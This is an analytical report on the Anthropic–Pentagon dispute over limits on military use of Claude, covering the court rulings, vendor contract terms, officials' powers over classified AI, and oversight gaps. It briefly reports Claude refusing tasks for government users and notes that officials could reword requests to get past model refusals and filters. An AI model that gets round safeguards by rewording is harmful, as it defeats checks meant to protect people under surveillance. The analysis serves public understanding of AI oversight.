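Anthropic's limits on what the Pentagon could do with Claude existed only in a contract, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove them. The dispute reached two federal courts, which had to decide whether the government may shut out a supplier that insists on limits. They applied different laws and reached different conclusions. Neither ruled on whether the limits bound the government while it used Claude.

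### How the negotiations broke down

Anthropic's military terms were already much looser than its public usage policy, even counting the exceptions it describes in public. By January 2026, the usage policy accepted by the department's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to facts the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed. The policy always banned "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The court took those words from a sworn declaration, so the policy's own wording may be longer and more precise.

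The dispute began when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors and subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From 4 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, traded emails and draft contract language.

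Amodei defended the surveillance ban because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models might remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would probably strengthen the one to surveillance, since a more capable model can do more with the same data.

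On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's contracts for AI services. After that, exempting Anthropic would have broken a general rule, and other suppliers could have asked for the same exemption.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. On 24 February he met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth also said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

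He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

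At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have forced Amazon, which hosts Claude and sells cloud services to the Pentagon, to choose between the two.

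The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

### The two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, because it worried that a global technology industry left defence systems open to attack. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Before using it, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. The law lets him keep a supplier out of national security systems but gives him no power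 over other agencies or contractors' unrelated business.

The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose key provision is section 4713 of Title 41. It defines supply chain risk similarly, but the risk may come from "any person", not only an adversary, and its list of possible acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate". It also allows a shortened procedure when there is an urgent national security interest, as Hegseth said there was.

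Challenges under the two laws also go to different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 act can petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. A challenge to a designation under the other law starts in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

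### The first rulings

Anthropic won at first. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until a court decides the case. It stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

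On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the department gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but found that its interests seemed mainly financial and that it had not shown that its speech was being chilled during the case.

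The April order largely left open who was right. The panel wrote that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk under section 4713, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The panel expedited the case and scheduled argument for 19 May. Together, the two rulings kept Anthropic out of defence contracts but let it keep selling to civilian agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon.

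### Judge Lin's judgment for Anthropic

Lin decided the California case on 27 August without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything.

Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied largely on the government's own words. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth announced the measures one day after Amodei's public refusal.

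The government argued that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because the department had said in a court filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin reasoned that if this was the fear, signing would not have spared Anthropic the measures, so its refusal to sign could not fully explain them.

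She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting without first telling the company its reasons or giving it a chance to respond. Given that chance, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's central mistake, which was believing that the company could reach into a deployed model.

Lin read section 3252's words about sabotage and subversion as aimed at covert acts, which are different from a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. The department had also skipped steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was also negotiating with Anthropic, and he dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. None of the letters to Congress discussed a milder measure. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

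Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not argued the point fully enough. Lin also agreed with the government that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her judgment therefore protects a supplier from punishment but doesn't give it a right to keep the department as a customer.

At the hearing, someone asked the government's lawyer whether it could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President. The lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no. Lin cited this as evidence of where the government's position could lead.

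### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. At the May hearing Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and both judges had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth on this kind of risk.

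The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word requires a bad motive because it appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority read it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, however good the reasons.

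Since the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, the majority had to explain why this was still dangerous. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes its reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical system might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. The court cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users and a disagreement over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation.

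Some of that evidence is weak. The law firm briefing *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited. The only refusals Lin describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. If the appeals court meant the same incident, it is little evidence of how Claude Gov behaves. Still, the worry about the next model is reasonable, because the department's tests might miss a broader refusal.

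The majority disagreed with Lin on almost every point of the constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its advocacy. It found no breach of due process, because the department promptly told the company of its decision and let the company contest it. The majority also said any procedural shortfalls were harmless, since an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin had found that Hegseth's commitment to his decision did not excuse the shortfalls, because he might have reconsidered with better information.

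Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the act to protect government systems from threats like foreign sabotage, not from an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

Both outcomes can be legally correct because the courts applied different definitions. Lin's required an adversary who might subvert a system, while the D.C. Circuit's required only a person who might manipulate one. Only Lin had to rule on Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, which are the clearest evidence of punishment. But the two designations came from the same department on the same day, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about why Hegseth acted, so at most one of them can be right about his motive.

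### What happened after the ruling

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same panel or before all of the court's active judges ("en banc"). It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also said that the ruling dropped the law's notice protections, conflicted with the circuit's earlier due process decisions, and ignored evidence of retaliation.

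A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the government opposed it, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That position is hard to reconcile with the panel's remark in April about novel and difficult questions. No ruling on the request had been reported by late November.

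The designation remains in force for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement by checking their Pentagon work for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology and certifying that they comply. Lin's permanent order still protects Anthropic elsewhere, and civilian agencies can buy from the company.

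Michael has since given a somewhat different account of the problem. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company's terms forbid using its software for battlefield management or weapons development. He argued that this makes Anthropic a risk because weapons developers supply the department.

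Anthropic's public policy contains those bans. But the company had agreed months earlier to drop most of its restrictions on the department, so the bans no longer divided the two sides. Michael's remark makes more sense as a point about contractors. An engineer at a missile company who uses ordinary commercial Claude is bound by the public policy, and the department has a real interest in whether that engineer can do the work. It is less clear why the department would need a security designation to deal with this, since the missile company could choose another AI supplier.

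### The best legal argument on each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a buyer may choose its tools. Nobody in either case disputed this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. An army that buys trucks would not let the manufacturer decide which roads the trucks may use. If a supplier rejects the buyer's terms, the buyer can go elsewhere without proving that those terms are wise. On this view, Anthropic's refusal was a business decision, and its press interviews didn't turn that decision into protected speech.

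The department did far more than stop buying Claude, which it could have done under its ordinary procurement powers and with Anthropic's help. It also attached a security label to the company and tried to stop thousands of private firms from dealing with it. The government told Lin that ordinary powers would not reach Anthropic as a subcontractor. She pointed out that Michael's memo never mentioned this concern and that the procurement rules appear to provide a way to address it.

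Anthropic's best argument is that the government may not use its buying power to punish a supplier for its views. Supreme Court decisions protect independent contractors from retaliation for speech, though courts apply a more lenient test when the government acts as a customer than when it acts as a regulator. Lin thought the measures went so far beyond choosing a supplier that the lenient test did not apply, and that they would fail it anyway.

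This argument also has a weakness, because Anthropic's opinions and its contract position were about the same two uses. The department would have wanted to replace Claude even if Amodei had never spoken to a reporter, so it is hard to attribute the end of the relationship to speech. The posts of 27 February and the attempted boycott are easier to attribute to speech, since they used the language of punishment and had no statutory basis.

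I don't think the two cases together give either side the right to set the limits. A developer may refuse to sell without its limits, and the government may refuse to buy with them. As long as the September ruling stands, the government can also treat a refusal as a security risk and keep the developer out of its contractors' defence work, so a developer that refuses can now lose much more business.

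### What the contracts say

OpenAI signed its classified amendment on the day Trump banned Anthropic. The excerpts OpenAI has published begin by letting the department use the company's system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The specific limits come next and refer back to the law.

OpenAI's system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, a January 2023 directive, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's clause therefore follows the directive, while Anthropic's ban also covered uses the directive would have allowed. OpenAI says its contract is tied to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a looser directive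 later would not loosen the contract. The department has not published its own interpretation.

On surveillance, the February text said that the handling of private information would comply with the Fourth Amendment, the main intelligence statutes and the department's directives. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, a ban it tied to the same laws and directives. After strong public criticism, OpenAI announced additions on 2 March, which state that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department understands this to rule out deliberate tracking, including with personal information it has bought. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a further change to the contract.

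Much less is known about Google and xAI, because their classified agreements have not been released. The Pentagon's announcement of 1 May, which covered Google and xAI's successor company SpaceX, says that the agreements allow "lawful operational use", and Hegseth's January order requires a clause of that kind. OpenAI accepted the same general permission and still got some limits, so the other two companies may have too.

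The table sets the terms side by side. The last two rows apply them to the location data cases discussed below.

| | Anthropic's military terms | OpenAI, 27 February | OpenAI with the 2 March additions | Google and xAI, classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses allowed by a military usage policy | "All lawful purposes" | Same | "Lawful operational use" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | Must follow existing law; no "unconstrained monitoring" | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | Not public |
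| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Banned where law or policy requires human control | Same | Not public |
| NSA and similar agencies | Could use Claude Gov | No published exclusion | Excluded unless the contract changes | Not public |
| Tracing protesters with bought location data | Banned | Allowed if the department's view of the law is right | Banned | Probably as OpenAI in February |
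| Finding a foreign agent in the same data | Unclear | Allowed if lawful | Probably allowed | Probably allowed if lawful |

### A hard case: location data bought from brokers

Brokers sell the location records that phone apps collect, and no independent court has ruled on whether the government may buy them without a warrant. Such purchases are therefore a good test of a clause that depends on the word "lawful".

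Suppose a military office buys phone location data for a million people in an American city and asks a model to list every phone that was at two political protests, with the address where each one is kept overnight. A clerk would need months to do this by hand, if he could do it at all, but a model with the right software might finish in an afternoon.

Anthropic's terms would almost certainly forbid this request. It is bulk surveillance of Americans, the kind of use Amodei had in mind when he said the law had not caught up with AI. The ban applies whether or not the purchase was legal. Its main weakness is the word "mass", since a search for ten named people might not count as mass surveillance.

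OpenAI's February terms are much weaker on this point. Their general permission seems to cover the purchase if the government's lawyers think it is lawful. A critic could call the search "unconstrained monitoring", but the department could answer that its own directives constrain it and that data anyone can buy is not private information.

The March additions forbid the same request fairly clearly, because the office is deliberately tracking Americans and the text mentions purchased data. A lawyer might argue from the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", that the clause bans only what those laws already ban. But that reading would leave the sentence about purchased data with almost no effect, and courts generally try to avoid such readings.

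If the office is instead looking for one suspected foreign agent, the model has to go through the movements of all million people to find him. The March terms probably allow this, because the tracking of the other 999,999 isn't deliberate. Anthropic's terms are unclear here. Its military policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, but Amodei had specifically warned about a model that collects more on Americans than its user intended. The search results could also stay on file, and another office could later use them for a different purpose.

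For Google and xAI, the answer to both requests depends on the law, unless their unpublished contracts say otherwise. The executive branch would decide what the law allows, at least at first, and it might never have to defend its view in court.

OpenAI got a surveillance limit that is in some respects more detailed than the one Anthropic lost its contracts over. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that Anthropic might have got something similar. It is still unclear why the department accepted such a term from OpenAI but designated Anthropic. It may have objected less to a limit when the contract began by allowing all lawful uses, or, as Lin's findings suggest, it may have objected more to the public argument than to the limit.

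### What the courts left undecided

No court has decided who interprets "lawful" when the two parties disagree. Both cases were about excluding Anthropic, so neither judge had to decide whether buying location data is legal, or whether a supplier that had accepted the clause could refuse a use it thought illegal. No court has ruled on the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act either. If the government can use that act to make a developer supply a model without its limits, the right to refuse a sale gives the developer much less protection.

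It is also uncertain whether the September ruling reaches limits that the government has agreed to. If training a model to refuse is manipulation whatever the motive, then OpenAI and every other developer that trains for safety manipulate their models too. A later Secretary who disliked OpenAI's limits could try to use the same statute against the company. According to National Law Review, the decision may turn the act into a tool against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. But the majority relied on particular facts, including past refusals and a dispute about an operation, so a court could confine the ruling to suppliers in open disagreement with the department.

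The largest question the dispute left open is whether a developer's limits bind a government that has accepted them. The department used Claude under the two bans for about a year, and Anthropic never sued it for breaking them. The record also leaves some doubt about who promised to respect the bans. Lin describes a usage policy that the department's platform partners agreed to, and Michael's memo refers to terms in a contract with "our Prime contractor". If only Palantir or another middleman made the promise, Anthropic might have a claim against that company but not against the Pentagon. OpenAI is better placed to bring a claim against the Pentagon because it has a direct agreement.

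The government has treated such terms as meaningful when doing so helped its case. Michael defended the disputed operation by saying that the terms of service "clearly permitted" it, which suggests that he regarded the terms as binding. In court, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had enough legal protection because, among other things, it could sue for breach of contract. They did not say what the company would get if it won. When the federal government breaks a contract, American courts usually award money and rarely order it to comply. A developer that proved the government was running a surveillance programme forbidden by the contract might therefore receive damages while the programme continued. The people under surveillance, who were not parties to the contract, would have to bring their own case.

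## How many officials could direct such a system?

There appears to be no public count of the people who can direct a frontier model on an American classified network. The Pentagon reports how many people have used GenAI.mil, but not how many can decide what a model is for or change its limits. By a rough estimate from public documents, about 20 people, from the President down, hold relevant written powers over the Pentagon's systems, and the subordinates who can use those powers on their behalf probably number in the hundreds.

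An exact count would be difficult even for someone inside the department, because senior officials delegate their powers through internal memos and some of the rules are secret. Hegseth's January AI strategy has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11, his June memorandum on AI in national security. Officials also blacked out the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract before The Intercept received it. The number also varies by system. A colonel who sets up AI tools for her own staff directs those tools but is an ordinary user of GenAI.mil.

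### Three counts

People who use a system, people who can direct it, and people who can stop an order should be counted separately. An analyst who only asks the system questions is a user. Someone who switches off a filter or gives a new office access is directing it.

People who can stop an order are the hardest to count, because a refusal often achieves nothing on its own. A lawyer whose signature is required can stop an order by refusing to sign. If one of 40 analysts refuses, the other 39 finish the work, though 20 refusing together might stop it. A careful count therefore needs separate figures for people who can stop an order alone and people who could do so only as a group.

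The three counts can change independently. Hegseth opened GenAI.mil to about three million people, and 1.7 million had used it by the end of August, but there is no sign that more than a few offices can change its terms. When the department moved its classified work off Claude, a few officials changed the model for everyone who had relied on it, though the number of users may have stayed the same.

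The number of people who can stop an order could also fall while the other two counts stay the same. In April 2026 the military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a human currently initiates each action, but the new doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An officer who can now stop a strike by doing nothing would then have to step in to stop it, perhaps within seconds. The doctrine describes a possible future, and the Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

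### What each official can decide alone

Most of the written powers come from Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), NSPM-11, and a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The table summarises them for the main officials in the chain, along with powers that the Anthropic dispute revealed.

| Official | Can decide alone | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| President | Policy for all security agencies; whether to create a new combatant command | Courts; notice to Congress of a new command |
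| Secretary of Defense | Contract terms for the whole department; excluding a supplier | Procurement law and the courts |
| Deputy Secretary | Waiving the senior review of an autonomous weapon | Urgent military need, and a request from one of four officials |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | First ruling on refused requests for data | Can pass disputes up to the Deputy Secretary |
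| Chief Digital and AI Officer | Releasing department data to cleared users; benchmarks for buying models | Users need a valid purpose; security rules apply |
| Combatant commander | How to use approved systems in operations | Approvals for autonomous weapons; law of war |
| Head of an intelligence agency | How the agency uses models; exceptions for suppliers the policy would exclude | One year at most; written report to the White House |
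| Network owner, such as DISA | Whether a model may run on the network | Pressure to accept other offices' security approvals |

The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, has unusually broad influence over the models. He negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memo that justified excluding it, and speaks publicly about the choice of models for classified networks. Hegseth also told him to set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy does not list the board's members, so it is unclear whether Michael could grant a waiver alone.

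Hegseth weakened some officials' power to refuse data requests. Models need data, and an office might not want to hand over sensitive records. Under the strategy, an office that denies a request from the Chief Digital and AI Officer has to justify the denial to Michael within seven days. Michael then resolves the matter or sends it to the Deputy Secretary, so the office can withhold the data only if one of them agrees.

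Network owners are under similar pressure. Security officials have to authorise a model before it runs on a network, which can take months. Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's authorisations quickly and to have new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Some of the delays were surely bureaucratic, but the officials causing them were also among the few people who could keep a model off a network.

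The heads of the security agencies gained power over suppliers in June. In NSPM-11, Trump told the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy. They can make exceptions of up to a year, but each head must personally report them to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. The agency head therefore makes each choice, and there is a written record of it, at least inside the White House.

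The estimate of about 20 comes from adding up the offices involved in the Pentagon's systems:

- the President, the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary
- the under secretaries for research, acquisition and policy
- the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior military officer
- the Chief Digital and AI Officer, the chief information officer and the head of DISA
- the 11 combatant commanders, a number implied by Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, who describes a planned new command as the twelfth

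That makes 21 people, not counting the heads of the armed services, who run many systems of their own, or the civilian intelligence agencies. If each of the 21 had 10 to 20 subordinates able to change a system's settings, the total would be about 230 to 440. The number of subordinates is a guess, but a comparable group, the officials who can decide that new information is secret, also numbers in the hundreds, according to an Air Force notice described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Even 440 would be about one for every 4,000 people who have used GenAI.mil.

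### Who can approve an autonomous weapon

The clearest public rules on whose approval is required concern autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Before the department formally develops most such weapons, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve. Before it fields one, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

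The reviewing officials have to verify, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force and that the weapon works within set limits of time and place. Testing and a legal review should be complete by the second review. Four senior officials have to agree at one stage or another, and any one of them can block the weapon.

In an urgent case, two people can be enough, because any one of the four may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiration date for waivers. A separate paragraph requires the armed services to have lawyers review their weapons. The waiver clause doesn't mention that requirement, so the legal review probably still applies.

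Steven Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary, also oversees the office that develops, buys and fields the military's unmanned and autonomous systems, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). So he can waive the review of a weapon that his own office wants to field. Michael's Barrier Removal Board might offer another way to avoid the review, because the directive is department policy, not a statute. But the directive has its own waiver procedure, and it would be odd for a general memo to override it implicitly.

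Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole. It also reports that in 2019 a Defense Department spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. This evidence is old and concerns an earlier version of the directive, but it suggests that the review provided very little protection in its first seven years.

The review would not cover most of what frontier models reportedly do for the military. If a model suggests targets and an officer chooses among them, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous at most and needs no senior review. The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. So neither the reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran nor the NSA's reported hacking with Mythos would need approval from the four officials.

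These rules may change. Trump gave Hegseth 90 days from 5 June, or until 3 September, to update the directive, and it is unclear whether Hegseth has done so. The 2023 version took effect with only the approval of Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, so one official can change the rules about how many people must agree.

A planned Autonomous Warfare Command would give more people a say in which weapons to use. Hegseth announced it in September, and it is due by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that planning was under way in early December. The President can create the command himself but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

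The same project would let each combatant commander choose a different mix of autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. About a dozen commands would make choices now made in Washington. This is some evidence that control is not always passing to fewer people, though a dozen commanders are still very few.

### Company staff with a say

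Company employees can also direct these systems, mostly before delivery. The people who train a model decide what it tends to refuse, and a chief executive can withhold the next version. If the chief executive of OpenAI, Google or SpaceX withheld a model, it would matter a good deal, although the department could turn to the other two companies.

After delivery, the number of company employees who can restrict a model's use depends on who hosts it. OpenAI has not said how many of its employees can change a filter or block a request. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in court, none of its employees could do either for Claude Gov. Engineers who work alongside military units could refuse to set up a particular tool, though the unit might ask for another engineer.

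NSPM-11 may reduce these numbers further. In it, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or make major changes to it, "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". If that condition applies to the whole list, OpenAI can keep its filters as long as the government agrees to them. If it applies only to major changes, a filter that blocks a lawful request may already break the policy. The wording allows both readings, and the department has not published its own.

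A company that insists on its limits also risks losing its other government work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the memorandum as requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. OpenAI's staff may therefore be reluctant to use their switch, even if it works.

### A worked example

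In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an agency holds the messages and travel records of 5,000 members of a domestic political movement, and a senior official unlawfully orders his staff to pick 200 of them for surveillance.

In the past, 40 analysts would each have read 125 files. A lawyer would have approved the legal basis, and a supervisor would have assigned the work and signed the final list. Thirty analysts could still have finished the work, somewhat late, so stopping it would have required at least 11 of the 40 to refuse together.

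Suppose two officials now do the job with AI agents that read the files, draft the legal memo and produce the list, and both officials must log in to use the system. In one version, the agency runs the model with no outside filters. In the other, the developer runs the safety systems, and three of its employees review any request that a filter flags.

To compare the arrangements, suppose each participant has a 3 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others. Suppose also that the developer's filter flags this kind of request half the time, and that the developer's reviewers block four out of five flagged requests.

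| | 40 analysts, a lawyer and a supervisor | Two officials, no safety stack | Two officials, developer's safety stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who must agree | 2 (lawyer and supervisor) | 2 | 2, and the reviewers if the filter flags it |
| People who could stop it only as a group | 40 analysts, if 11 refuse | None | None |
| People who could refuse or object | 42 | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Chance that someone objects or blocks it | 72% | 6% | 44% |

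The first figure is 1 − 0.97^42, and the second is 1 − 0.97^2. In the third case, the task goes ahead unchallenged only if both officials stay silent and the company fails to block it, so the figure is 1 − 0.97^2 × 0.6.

In every column, two people must agree unless a filter flags the request. The agency has therefore kept its formal approvals and would still satisfy a rule requiring two signatures. But it has lost the 40 analysts who knew about the order and could have objected, even though they had no formal veto. One analyst's objection might not have stopped the work, but it could have reached a court or a newspaper.

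The developer's safety stack restores some of that check, but how much depends on what information reaches the filter. If the officials never mention the political movement and the filter flags only 5 percent of such requests, the chance of an objection or a block falls from 44 percent to about 10 percent. If the contract lets the department overrule the company, that chance returns to 6 percent. The model might also refuse, but the officials could reword the request and try again.

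Assuming that people decide independently overstates the chance of an objection under the old arrangement. Colleagues who share training, loyalties and a fear of losing their clearances tend to stay silent together, and if all 42 thought exactly alike, the chance of an objection would be 3 percent. The assumption may also overstate the chance under the new arrangement, because a senior official who needs only two people can pick two who will not object.

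The example also leaves out some people who could still refuse, such as whoever released the records and the surveillance teams who would have to act on the list. A real agency would lose fewer potential objectors than the table shows, unless it automated those steps too.

### The objection that few people have always given the orders

Defenders of these deployments could reply that military power has always worked this way. A president can order an air strike without asking the pilots, and the 21 officials who hold written powers over the Pentagon's models are hardly fewer than those who can deploy an aircraft carrier. On this view, a frontier model is another tool under what Trump's memorandum calls "an unbroken chain of command and accountability", which begins with an election.

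That is right about who gives the orders, but carrying them out used to take many more people. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, published by the National Defense University, describes the department's AI push as a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority". The example suggests, more specifically, that the same officials keep their authority but no longer need the people who once carried out their orders. Some writers fear this would also make a coup easier.

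How much that matters depends on whether large staffs ever restrained the officials directing them. An analyst with 125 files might never learn what the list was for, because secrecy rules limit each person to the information their job requires. Soldiers and intelligence officers also train to follow orders, and most orders are lawful. AI agents could even leave a fuller record than 40 analysts would, but someone independent would have to read it.

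However, subordinates can limit a leader without refusing orders. He has to find 42 people and expect that one of them may talk. To screen 500,000 people at the same rate, he would need 4,000 analysts, who would be very hard to hide and might cost more than he could spend. Two officials with enough computing power might do it with the same AI agents, so AI can make it practical to run some unlawful programmes that were previously too large to attempt.

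AI will probably replace people in some military work sooner than in others. Bombing a city still takes pilots, mechanics and weapons crews, and many of them would have to cooperate until autonomous weapons replace them. Analysis, surveillance and hacking consist mostly of reading, writing and running software, so AI agents can replace people there first. Directive 3000.09 requires senior approval for some autonomous weapons, but it has no equivalent requirement for AI agents that do this office work.

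## What oversight covers classified use of these models?

Nearly every body that oversees American defence and intelligence work has some right to examine classified AI systems, but none appears to have published a finding about a frontier model on a classified network. One reason is that the deployments are recent and a serious audit can take a year or more. Another reason is that the main rules on what agencies could do with such systems ended in June 2026, and overseers need rules to judge conduct against.

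### The rules in force in late 2026

President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25) in October 2024. A companion framework covered AI in national security systems, which US law defines as systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons, and any that hold classified information. The framework banned some uses, named "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum risk-management practices, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

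The banned uses included tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. Agencies also had to list their high-impact uses every year. The public would never have seen most of those lists, but an inspector or a congressional committee would have known from them what to ask for.

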